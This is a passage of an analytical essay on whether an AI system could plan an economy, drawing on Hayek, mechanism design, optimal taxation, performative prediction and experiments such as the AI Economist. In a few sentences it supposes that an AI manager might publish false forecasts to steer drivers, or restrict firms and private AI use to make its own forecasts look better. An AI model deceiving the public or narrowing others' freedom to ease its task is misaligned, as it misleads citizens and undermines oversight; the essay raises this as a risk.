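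The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita went ahead despite the rest of the company's objections, and the Walkman sold. The essay concludes that no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

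This is good evidence against relying on surveys, but weaker evidence against planning. Sony was a hierarchy too, and Morita had the authority to overrule his colleagues. An AI manager could also build a few thousand players and see whether anyone bought them. The advantage of competition is that an idea can go ahead without convincing any particular person. If ten firms judge independently and each has a 10% chance of backing a good but strange idea, the chance that at least one backs it is about 65%, compared with 10% for a single planner with the same judgement. The planner could ask ten AI systems to review each idea, but if these were copies of one model, they would probably all reject the same ones.

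The economist Israel Kirzner thought planners face a deeper difficulty, which is that they don't know what they have missed. In *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984), he imagines a man looking for someone's telephone number. The man doesn't realise that the person is in the same room, or perhaps that he should be talking to somebody else. Searching harder won't help him. Central planners are in a worse position, because they would have to know where to look among the scattered facts of a whole society.

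Kirzner argued that markets reduce this problem by rewarding alertness, the ability to notice opportunities that others have overlooked. If a machine sells for 50 in one town and 80 in the next, anyone who notices can profit by moving it, even if they had never planned to trade in machines. Prices are useful here because they are out of balance. He criticised economists who credit the market with accurate prices, since scattered knowledge makes prices inaccurate.

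In another of Kirzner's stories, retold by the Cosmos Institute, a mother buys a five-dollar toy that soothes her baby, then realises it is only marbles in a plastic container. She could have made it at home for less than a dollar, but the idea had never occurred to her. An AI system could run through the possible uses of everything in her kitchen, so computing power might replace some alertness. An AI manager could also scan the country's records for idle machines in one town and shortages in another. It would be less likely to find an opportunity that depended on something nobody had thought to record. Parson's Pigovian Max would keep Kirzner's traders, because it lets buyers and sellers agree on the first price. However, its taxes would need to leave traders enough profit to make looking for opportunities worthwhile.

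These claims about discovery are hard to test. Neither side in Fernández Salguero's simulation can invent a product or a method, and innovation appears there only as a type of loss. Hayek said in his lecture that an artificial contest would reveal little of interest if the observer knew all the facts beforehand. But if nobody knows the facts, we can't measure how many competition failed to find. Hayek relied instead on the history of civilisation, which he thought favoured competitive societies. That is some evidence, though those societies differed from others in many ways besides competition.

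### A model of when headquarters should take over

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, built an economic model to find out how far AI undermines Hayek's argument. It has two local managers and a headquarters, for instance two café managers and the head office of their chain. Events happen in three stages:

1. The parties agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each of them makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
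3. They earn money and divide it. Each gets the average of what they would add if the parties joined the business one at a time, taken over all the possible orders. (Economists call this the Shapley value.)

A manager who could run her café alone has something to fall back on, so she gets a larger share of the surplus and has more reason to make an effort. Nobody receives the full value of their own effort, so everybody does too little. An arrangement that strengthens their incentives therefore raises the total surplus.

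Which arrangement is better depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share, from 0 to 1, of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could achieve without headquarters.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort by one manager when she and headquarters work with her café alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, this partnership adds λv/6 to her incentive. If she owns her café, it adds v/6, and her fallback adds another αv/2. The value all three create together adds the same amount in both cases, so her incentive is stronger under central ownership if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. With α = 0.2, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés,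 so centralisation produces more surplus whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

The model represents Hayek's argument as the case where only the manager of each café knows her customers' tastes and she can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters can own both buildings but can't use either café without its manager. When headquarters deals with one manager, the other café is useless to both of them, so owning the two together brings no coordination gain. Headquarters' ownership also deprives each manager of her fallback. In this case, local ownership produces more surplus however large λ is.

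If AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can buy along with the café, the first threshold applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is already happening. Their examples include systems that read old documents, copy expert workers' habits from transcripts, or find sales patterns that no shopkeeper could see.

Headquarters also has to process what it receives. Suppose there are N local managers, and headquarters can process the information from only K of their businesses in time to act on it. If the managers are alike, centralisation is certain to produce more surplus when

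λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers and α = 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as headquarters' capacity grows:

| Businesses headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

At K = 10, the condition is met only if coordination makes effort twelve times as valuable. At K = 100, a gain of slightly over 20% is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may still be better when λ is below the threshold.

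Much of this fall comes from comparing only two arrangements, in which headquarters owns either everything or nothing. A headquarters that owns 100 cafés but can follow only 10 gets no coordination gain from the other 90. By the same algebra, taking over only the 10 it can follow would be worthwhile once λ passed about 1.2. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to centralise less, and more becomes worth centralising as capacity grows.

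The model compares the surplus produced by different forms of ownership, but does not measure well-being or how fairly the surplus is shared. Suppose central ownership raised the surplus from 100 to 120 while the managers' part fell from 60 to 30. This would be an improvement by the model's measure, and it might be one for the chain, but a society that wanted to share benefits fairly would need to know who the managers were and what happened to them.

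An AI manager would also need kinds of knowledge that a chain of cafés can mostly ignore. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that software companies have nothing like the price system to gather what their employees know about possible harms. A developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but regard this as a technical detail. A colleague who understands what it means for users' privacy may never hear about it. Hayek's argument for prices doesn't cover such cases, because the price of tin can reflect its scarcity without reflecting that a tin mine is poisoning its neighbours. The manager would be competing more with inspectors, journalists and courts than with markets to gather this kind of knowledge.

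### Cookies, Walmart and market concentration

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their model with examples of companies that used computers to move decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields explained that the store manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, which let central staff see sales of each product in real time. Central staff decided what each store stocked, and from 1991 another system generated the store's replacement orders automatically.

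They also cite US figures showing that the share of retail sales going to the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger.

These trends fit the model but are weak evidence that AI causes centralisation, because most of them began long before modern AI. Market concentration also measures how large firms are, not who makes the decisions inside them, and a large chain can leave many decisions to its store managers. In the most direct AI example, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop in 2025, and it made some very bad choices and failed to make a profit. This was an early trial, so it is weak evidence about what later systems could do.

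Even strong evidence about firms would not extend easily to a whole society. Walmart plans on an enormous scale, but it buys goods and hires workers at prices that reflect what other firms and people will accept. If it misjudges what customers want, they can shop elsewhere, and it learns of the mistake from lost sales. A manager that had replaced all other firms could not use such prices or learn of its mistakes by losing customers to competitors.

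### Reasons why decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that could work against centralisation. People may stay better than machines at reading faces, handling objects or dealing with rare cases for which there is little data. Even a fully automated economy might need local decisions where signals take too long to arrive, just as a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Laws may require human doctors, pilots and judges, or limit how much data one organisation can pool, and people may want humans to make some decisions even when machines are equally good at them. They expect the technical obstacles to shrink as AI improves and decisions to become much more centralised overall, but they say local decisions may work better in turbulent periods.

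In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI will push mainly towards either centralisation or decentralisation. He points out that much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. In a restaurant chain, head-office staff know about marketing and supply chains, whereas a franchise manual sets out many of the local manager's tasks. If AI makes knowledge easier to transfer, the local manager might learn what head-office staff know and leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move from headquarters to local managers, but think that the need for coordination would still favour centralisation.

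Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. In the model, this would raise α. If 100 managers on their own could achieve 80% of the value of their extra effort, instead of 20%, the threshold at full capacity would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. Coordination might also come without central ownership. Online platforms such as Shopify give small sellers logistics, payment and analysis tools that used to require a large company, and leave business decisions to the sellers.

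All this depends on who gets access to the technology. Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, and that it spread faster than computers or the internet did. But a person using a chatbot has far less computing power than a government, and if the most capable systems stayed in a few hands, α might hardly rise while K rose a great deal. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

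The reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute's essay thought it explained well why a fully planned economy won't happen, but didn't rule out a society far more centralised than today's. This seems right. The arguments about tacit and undiscovered knowledge are good reasons for an AI manager to leave many decisions to others, and they are strong objections to Quantity Max. They are a much weaker objection to a manager that sets taxes and budgets and watches how people respond.

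### If AI makes the economy more complex

As the manager's capacity grew, the economy could change too, because firms and citizens would also use AI. They could design more products, write more elaborate contracts and change their plans more often, all of which would give the manager more to track. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this possibility a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

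Under their formula, a more powerful computer might not be enough. If headquarters' capacity rises from 10 businesses to 100 while the number of businesses rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold is still about 12, because it depends mainly on the ratio of the number of businesses (N) to headquarters' capacity (K). The manager is ten times more capable but no closer to running the economy. A national AI manager could easily have more computing power than any single firm but less than all of them together.

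Complexity could also favour the centre. If every business had to deal directly with every other, 100 businesses would need 9,900 one-way links, and 1,000 would need 999,000. A central hub would cut these to 100 and 1,000. A more interdependent economy might therefore have a higher λ, and AI agents working for firms could send the hub detailed records of everything they did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ, K or α for any real economy, so their model can't predict which effect would be larger.

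A manager that was falling behind could also simplify the economy by standardising products, licensing fewer firms or restricting private use of AI. Each step would make the economy easier to run and might improve the manager's record at meeting its forecasts. But fewer people would be trying things the manager hadn't thought of, and nobody could count the inventions lost as a result.

People might also stop learning things that the manager needs to know. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge* describes a February 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar on what they call knowledge collapse. In their model, a good decision combines knowledge that a community shares with knowledge of one's own situation. Somebody who works out a problem for herself learns about her own case and adds a little to the shared stock. If AI gives accurate enough personal advice, she has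 less reason to make the effort, and if many people cut back sharply, the shared stock can dwindle.

One objection in the essay is that people also learn for reasons other than efficiency. That is true of someone who studies birds for pleasure, but less true of Hayek's shipper, who learned about empty holds because he could make a living from them. If the manager took over his decisions, he would have little reason to keep finding such things out. The manager's early results might therefore be misleadingly good, since it would start with everything that shippers, shopkeepers and bank managers had learned while they still made the decisions.

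## Whether people would report truthfully and act as planned

An AI manager would have to get much of the information it needs from people who gain or lose by its decisions. If it gives more money to those who report greater needs, people have a reason to exaggerate theirs. If it taxes people according to their ability, they have a reason to hide what they can do.

Governments already have this problem. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who could receive benefits, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

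The manager could audit people and fine those who lied. But if a lie gains someone £1,000 and the chance of an audit is 5%, the fine has to exceed £20,000 for lying to lose them money on average. Few people who claim benefits could pay that, and some of those fined would have made honest mistakes.

A better approach would be to find a rule under which people gain nothing by lying. In economics, a mechanism is a rule that determines an outcome and payments from people's reports or actions. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if reporting truthfully is each person's best choice.

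### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a result about voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking, unless the rule has a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

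In the earlier vote between a hospital, a school and a railway, for example, the hospital could beat the school and then lose to the railway, Ann's last choice. If Ann votes for the school in the first round instead of the hospital, her first choice, the school wins both rounds and she gets her second choice.

Asking for scores instead of rankings wouldn't solve the problem. Gibbard proved more generally that in any procedure that doesn't use chance, has no dictator and has at least three possible outcomes, a person's best move sometimes depends on what the others do.

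But the theorem leaves several possibilities open. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Drawing one ballot at random and following it also makes honesty the best choice, but few people would want to choose a health service that way. The theorem also assumes that people might rank the options in any order, which isn't always true. Suppose five citizens want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each is less happy the further the rate is from their ideal. If the manager takes the average, the rate is 30%, and the citizen who wants 40% can get it by asking for 90%. If the manager takes the middle answer instead, the rate stays at 30% even if she asks for 90%. A society could also choose its dislike of inequality, ε, by taking the middle answer, but most policies involve more than one number.

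The theorem also doesn't imply that people would lie often, since a voter has to know roughly how others will vote before she can tell which lie would help. Not knowing this has probably kept many voters honest. An AI assistant that predicted other people's votes could remove that obstacle to lying.

### Charging people for changing a decision

The theorem concerns votes without payments. If people can pay, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism makes honesty each person's best choice. Everyone states what a project is worth to them in money, and it goes ahead if the total is above zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision then pays whatever the change costs everybody else.

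Suppose a new road would be worth £30 to Nina but cost Olga £20 and Paul £5 in noise. The total is +£5, so the road goes ahead. Without Nina's report, the total would have been −£25 and the road would not have gone ahead. She therefore pays £25, which leaves her £5 better off. Olga and Paul pay nothing, because leaving out either one's report would not have changed the decision.

Olga could stop the road by claiming that it would cost her £40, which would bring the total to −£15. But because her report would have changed the decision, she would have to pay the £25 that Nina and Paul would together have gained, and she would avoid a loss of only £20. Nina can't gain by lying either. If she says the road is worth £26 to her, she still pays £25, because the price depends only on the other reports. If she says £24, the road isn't built, even though it was worth £5 more to her than she would have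 paid.

The mechanism fails if people collude. If Olga and Paul both claim a loss of £40, either claim alone would stop the road, so neither person changes the decision and both pay nothing. One person with two online accounts could do the same.

It also collects money that it can't give to anyone involved without giving them a reason to lie. Without compensation, Olga loses £20 and Paul loses £5, so it would seem fair to give them Nina's £25. But if they received whatever they claimed to lose, Paul could claim £9 instead of £5. The road would still go ahead, Nina would pay £29, and Paul would make a profit of £4. In general, no mechanism of this kind can always pick the efficient project, make honesty everyone's best choice and pay out exactly what it takes in. A local council could give the surplus to another town, but a national decision affects almost everyone, so there is hardly anyone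 else to give it to.

The last difficulty is that money bids give the rich more weight. If Nina earns ten times as much as the others, a pound may add only about a tenth as much to her well-being. On a scale where Olga and Paul lose 25, she gains about 3, so the road lowers total well-being. The manager could correct for this by scaling down the bids of the rich, but then people would have a reason to hide their income or earn less.

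### Taxing ability

In 1971, the economist James Mirrlees analysed the same difficulty in taxation. A government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so it can't tell whether someone with a low income is unable to earn more or would rather have the free time. If it taxes high incomes to help people with low ones, some able people will work less.

Suppose Fay can produce seven units of goods in a standard day and Gus can produce one. Each person's well-being is 1 plus the natural logarithm of the goods they consume, minus half the square of the time they work, measured in standard days. Each extra hour of work therefore lowers well-being more than the last.

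| | Total output | Fay's work | Gus's work | Fay's well-being | Gus's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| 50% tax, shared equally | 6.0 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 2.14 | 1.45 |
| Best utilitarian plan, ability hidden | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Best utilitarian plan, ability visible | 10.0 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 2.59 |

The 50% tax raises total well-being, because Gus gains more than Fay loses. But it also reduces output by a quarter, since they keep only half of anything extra they produce.

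A manager that could see ability could charge Fay a fixed sum, however much or little she worked. She would keep everything extra she produced, so the tax wouldn't reduce her reward for working longer. A utilitarian manager would give Fay and Gus five units of goods each, because one more unit would then help both of them equally. It would have Fay do most of the work, because she produces seven times as much in an hour. Fay would be worse off than Gus, with the same goods and much less rest. The more productive person would end up worse off whatever the exact numbers, provided that people have the same tastes and that working longer doesn't change how much they enjoy goods.

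This plan would fail if Fay could hide her ability. Gus only has to produce a fifth of a unit, which Fay could do in about 3% of a day. By posing as Gus, she would get five units of goods and raise her well-being from 1.63 to 2.61. But the two of them would then produce only 0.4 of the ten units the plan hands out. A manager that can't observe ability therefore has to leave Fay at least as well off as she would be if she posed as Gus. She can always match his output in less time, so she ends up at least as well off as he does.

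More surveillance would weaken this protection. An AI manager with access to school records, medical data and everything people did at work might estimate ability far better than any tax office can. It could then move towards the last row of the table.

Some people will see this as an objection to maximising total well-being, not to the manager. The manager followed its instructions correctly, and a human official with the same instructions and information would do the same. A manager that could see ability and followed maximin instead would leave Fay and Gus equally well off, at about 2.03 each. Defenders of redistribution can add that Fay did nothing to deserve her talent, which is a reason to keep her from being much better off than Gus, but not to make her worse off than he is.

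Changing the formula solves only part of the problem, though. Under maximin, Fay still works about a fifth longer than she would untaxed. She also can't reduce her tax by choosing an easier life, just as a gifted surgeon who wanted to be a gardener would still owe a surgeon's tax.

Fay ends up worse off than Gus because of the objective, but the manager could impose such a tax under any formula because it can see her ability. A society that wanted people to choose their own work would have to limit what the manager could tax or find out.

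A real manager would also have to infer people's ability from indirect evidence. Björkegren and colleagues note that Mirrlees recommended using proxies where a government can't observe what people could earn. But if exam marks were a proxy, pupils who knew that high marks meant higher taxes for life would have a reason to do badly.

### How Soviet managers responded to targets

Soviet planners had the same trouble with factories. They often set next year's target by adding a little to this year's output. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tractors, could make 120, and pays its manager a bonus for meeting the target. If he makes 120, next year's target may be 125, and he will lose his bonus. He is better off making 102. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good results push up targets, which rarely come down. The economist Joseph Berliner, who drew on interviews with Soviet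 émigrés in the 1950s, found that managers understated what their factories could do and hoarded materials in case supplies failed.

Faster computers could make the ratchet effect worse. Parson counts Max's ability to adjust its plans in real time as an advantage, but a factory that expected a new target every week would have even more reason to hide high output. The AI manager could promise to leave targets alone for five years, but it would then have to ignore useful information, and a manager that always chose whatever looked best at the time would break the promise. Sensors could reveal idle machines, but not an improvement that a foreman had thought of and kept to himself.

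The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem, the soft budget constraint, in which a firm that can't cover its costs expects to be rescued rather than closed. Socialist governments regularly rescued such firms with subsidies, tax relief or cheap credit, so their managers had little reason to save on expensive inputs. This would undermine any system that guides firms by shadow prices, because a high price for steel won't deter a workshop that expects somebody else to pay for it.

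A manager's good intentions can soften the budget constraint on firms. Suppose closing a failing factory would do £100 million of harm to its workers and their town, while a rescue would cost £60 million. A manager that cares about well-being will rescue it. But if everyone running a factory expects a rescue, more factories will fail. Market economies have the same problem with large banks, but an AI manager would be responsible for every firm.

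### The Lucas critique

People also change their behaviour in response to general policies. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models of the economy could mislead governments for this reason. The patterns in past data depend on how people behaved under past policies, so when the policy changes, the patterns change too.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But the extra jobs lasted only until workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices.

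An AI manager would have far more data than economists had in 1976, but nearly all of it would come from societies that human governments and markets had run. For example, it might learn from this data that people save a tenth of their income. But if they save partly because they don't trust the state to look after them, they might save much less once the AI guaranteed everyone a comfortable old age. Trials in a few towns would help, but people in a trial know that it may end, and such small trials can't show how a policy would affect national prices. Economists disagree about how large such effects usually are, so the critique doesn't make every forecast useless.

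### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning researchers now study a broader version of the problem, which they call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast that people believed would change what they did. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast can still exist if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

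Suppose the manager publishes a forecast of the percentage of drivers who will take the coast road, and drivers avoid the road if they expect it to be busy. The actual percentage is 80 minus half the forecast, so a forecast of 20% brings 70% of drivers to the road. If the manager uses each day's figure as the next day's forecast, the next figures are 45%, 57.5% and 51.25%, and they eventually settle at about 53.3%, where the forecast comes true. But if drivers react more strongly, so that the actual percentage is 100 minus the forecast, the same first forecast of 20% makes the figures alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

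Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining settles down if ε < γ/β, provided the model's errors are mathematically well behaved. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply errors grow as the model moves away from its best setting, and β how strongly new data push the model towards a different setting. In the coast road example with squared errors, γ equals β, so ε has to be below 1. ε is 0.5 for the first group of drivers and 1 for the second.

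Nobody in this example is trying to cheat, which is why Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, say the problem is wider than Goodhart's law. Their other examples show that accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a prediction was useful. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely, so the prediction may come true partly because the bank made it.

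Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it is the best model for the data that appear after its release. They compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the new data counts against them, even though a different model might have produced better results. They also point out that a model can reduce its errors in two ways, by learning what people do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

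Unlike a small firm, an AI manager could steer a whole country. If it cut a town's transport and schools because it predicted the town would decline, the town would probably decline. The manager could also have a reason to publish false forecasts. If traffic flowed best with 40% of drivers on the coast road, the manager could get the first group of drivers to split that way by forecasting that 80% would take it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes that organisations assess predictive models by how strongly they could change their surroundings and how serious the changes would be, and an AI manager would rank high on both.

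### An experiment in Kenya

One way to deal with gaming is to predict it and adjust the rule in advance. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that imitated those that decide how much to lend by analysing phone use. It recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred about them. Borrowers had already learned to game lending apps. According to a news report the paper cites, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then took $30,000 in a day.

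The researchers first measured how easy each behaviour was to change by offering participants small payments for single actions, such as receiving more calls. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) "if the app guesses that you are a high income earner", and similar rewards if it guessed that they were intelligent or had other characteristics.

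They compared two kinds of formula. The standard kind used whichever behaviours best predicted the characteristic when nobody had a reason to pretend. The robust kind took account of how people were likely to change their behaviour, so it tended to rely less on behaviours that were easy to fake. When predicting income, for example, the standard formula rewarded people for receiving texts, and the robust one did not.

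| | Typical error in payments |
|---|---|
| Standard formula, kept secret | $3.78 |
| Standard formula, shown to participants | $4.64 |
| Robust formula, shown to participants | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula therefore increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust formula and publishing it increased the error by only 9.3%. The difference between the two published formulas was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. Participants who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, so secrecy protected accuracy. But people have a strong claim to know how a government decides what they receive, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows that secrets can leak.

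The usual alternative is to keep retraining the formula as people learn to game it. In one of the researchers' simulations, the retrained formula swung between two versions for a thousand rounds. Each version looked accurate on its training data but made large errors once people responded to it. The researchers chose numbers that made manipulation damaging, so the simulation shows that retraining can fail but not how often it would.

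The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will game an algorithm and that designers can limit the damage. It is weaker evidence about a national system, because the sums were small, the formulas used at most three behaviours, and phone use predicted income poorly even when nobody was gaming it. People who wanted more money from a government might also lobby, sue or vote, which participants could not do.

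Gaming can make a formula's results unfair as well as inaccurate. The researchers estimated that people near the top of the range in gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom. If the manager used such a formula to distribute benefits, some of the money would go to people who were good at gaming it instead of those in greatest need. The manager could reduce this problem by rewarding actions that are useful in themselves, such as studying for a well-designed exam, which teaches the pupil something. Rewarding a family for buying books is less useful, because the family may buy them only for the algorithm and never read them.

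A robust formula also depends on estimates of how hard each behaviour is to fake, and those can go out of date. Participants in Kenya had to send their own texts and make their own calls. An AI agent could do both continuously, so the manager would have to redo the estimates whenever such tools improved.

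## What experiments with AI-designed taxes and redistribution show

An AI manager would be easier to trust if it could test how people respond to a rule before imposing it on a country. Researchers have tried this with taxes and redistribution, in simulated economies and in short games with real people. The experiments are early and small, but they test the third degree of delegation fairly directly, because people set a goal and an AI system picks the policy.

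### Workers and a planner that learn together

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, simulated four workers who move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more for each house. A worker's score rises with its after-tax coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last, and falls the more it works.

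The workers start with no information about their world. They learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating the ones that raise their score. A second system, the planner, learns the same way. At the start of each of ten tax periods, it chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Every worker faces the same rates, and the program shares the revenue equally. The planner can see what everyone owns and earns but not how skilled they are, so it has the problem Mirrlees analysed.

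This two-level arrangement is hard to train because the planner and the workers each keep changing the problem the other has to solve. If the planner begins with random high taxes, the workers may learn that building is never worthwhile, and the planner then learns from workers that have stopped building. The researchers first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for varying its choices so that it kept exploring.

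The planner can pursue any objective that its designers can calculate. The researchers mainly used two. One multiplies total income by equality, defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same income. The other objective adds up the workers' utilities, weighting each by the inverse of the worker's income, so the utility of a worker with 10 coins counts ten times as much as that of a worker with 100. The researchers call this objective utilitarian, although Bentham's utilitarianism would weight both workers equally.

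### The Saez formula

The researchers compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate, τ, on an extra pound of income at each income level:

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is how much the government values an extra pound for people above that level, compared with an extra pound for the average person. α is large when a lot of income lies around that level and few people earn more. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which incomes rise when the share of an extra pound that people keep rises by 1%.

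A higher tax rate on income around £50,000 takes money from everybody who earns more than that, but it mainly discourages people who earn about £50,000 from earning more. The rate should therefore be high if many people earn more than £50,000, if the government places less value on an extra pound for them, and if people near that level hardly respond to the tax.

The formula needs only people's incomes and an estimate of e, but the best rate depends heavily on that estimate. If G is 0.2 and α is 1.5, the best rate is 38% when e is 0.87 and 15% when e is 3.

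### How large the gains were

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that the AI planner beat Saez's formula by 8% on utilitarian welfare and by 12% on equality times productivity. The original papers confirm these figures, but they also contain others:

| Version and number of workers | Gain in weighted welfare | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
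| 2020, four workers | – | 16% |
| 2021 and 2022, four workers | 8% | 12% |
| 2021, ten workers | 2% | 8.6% |

The 16% comes from the first version, for which the researchers estimated e from the workers' incomes and tax rates in the simulation and put the result into the formula. For the revised version, *The AI Economist* (2021), they also tried a range of values. The statistical estimate was about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3, so they used that value to make the comparison fairer. This probably explains part of the fall from 16% to 12%, though they changed other settings too. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) repeat the 8% and 12% in the journal version, also titled *The AI Economist*.

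The gains are smaller with ten workers, especially in weighted welfare. That is a reason not to assume that the 8% gain would hold in a country of millions, although two population sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The revised paper also describes a simpler economy in which each worker makes one decision about how much to work. Economists know that Saez's formula gives the best tax rates there, and the planner learned almost the same rates. This check suggests that the learning method finds the right answer in cases where the answer is known.

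The planner did better than Saez's formula in the larger simulation partly because the workers there trade with each other, which the formula doesn't represent. In the 2020 experiments, the least skilled workers earned money by gathering wood and stone and selling them to the most skilled builder. Under the Saez tax they gathered less, and the builder spent more time collecting its own materials. Under the planner's tax the builder bought more from the others, which raised output and spread income more evenly before any redistribution.

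The workers also learned to avoid tax by changing when they earned their income. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 50 coins and 10% on the rest. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 50 in total, but one that earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays only 35. The planner still beat its rivals even though the most skilled worker learned to alternate between high and low incomes. However, the simulation left out tax evasion, because the program reported every coin accurately and workers could not hide income.

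### The same taxes with human players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also paid people in the United States to play a version of the game online. Groups of four played several five-minute games under four systems: no taxes, the US federal rates of 2018, the Saez rates and a fixed set of rates from the AI planner. In one set of games, the AI's rates did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, and better than no taxes. In another set, they did better than all three alternatives on weighted welfare.

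The AI's rates worked with people even though the researchers had not retrained the planner, which is encouraging. They had only lowered the income brackets, because people produced less than the simulated workers. But the 16% advantage over Saez disappeared, and human behaviour may not be the only reason. The planner in the simulation could change its rates every period, whereas the human players faced one fixed schedule, which had been roughly level with Saez even among simulated workers. The researchers also switched off trading, the source of some of the planner's advantage, because they couldn't design a usable screen for it.

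Some human participants blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers had not done this, because they had learned that blocking was a waste of time when they could trade instead.

The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, after finding that players in some games had lost their connection or never moved. But a tax that made people give up would also lower output, so this cutoff could have hidden a tax's failure.

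### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

Zheng and colleagues had to choose the planner's objective themselves. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* by training an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind.

Their participants played an online game in groups of four. At the start of every round, the same player received 10 coins and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player decided how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule then divided it among the players.

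If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player gains more by keeping their own coins and taking a share of what the others put in.

The researchers compared three standard rules. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, which the rules divide as follows:

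| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poor players for contributing most of the little they have. But the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins, including the 5 they kept, and would have had 10 by contributing nothing. If the richer player stops contributing, there is much less to share.

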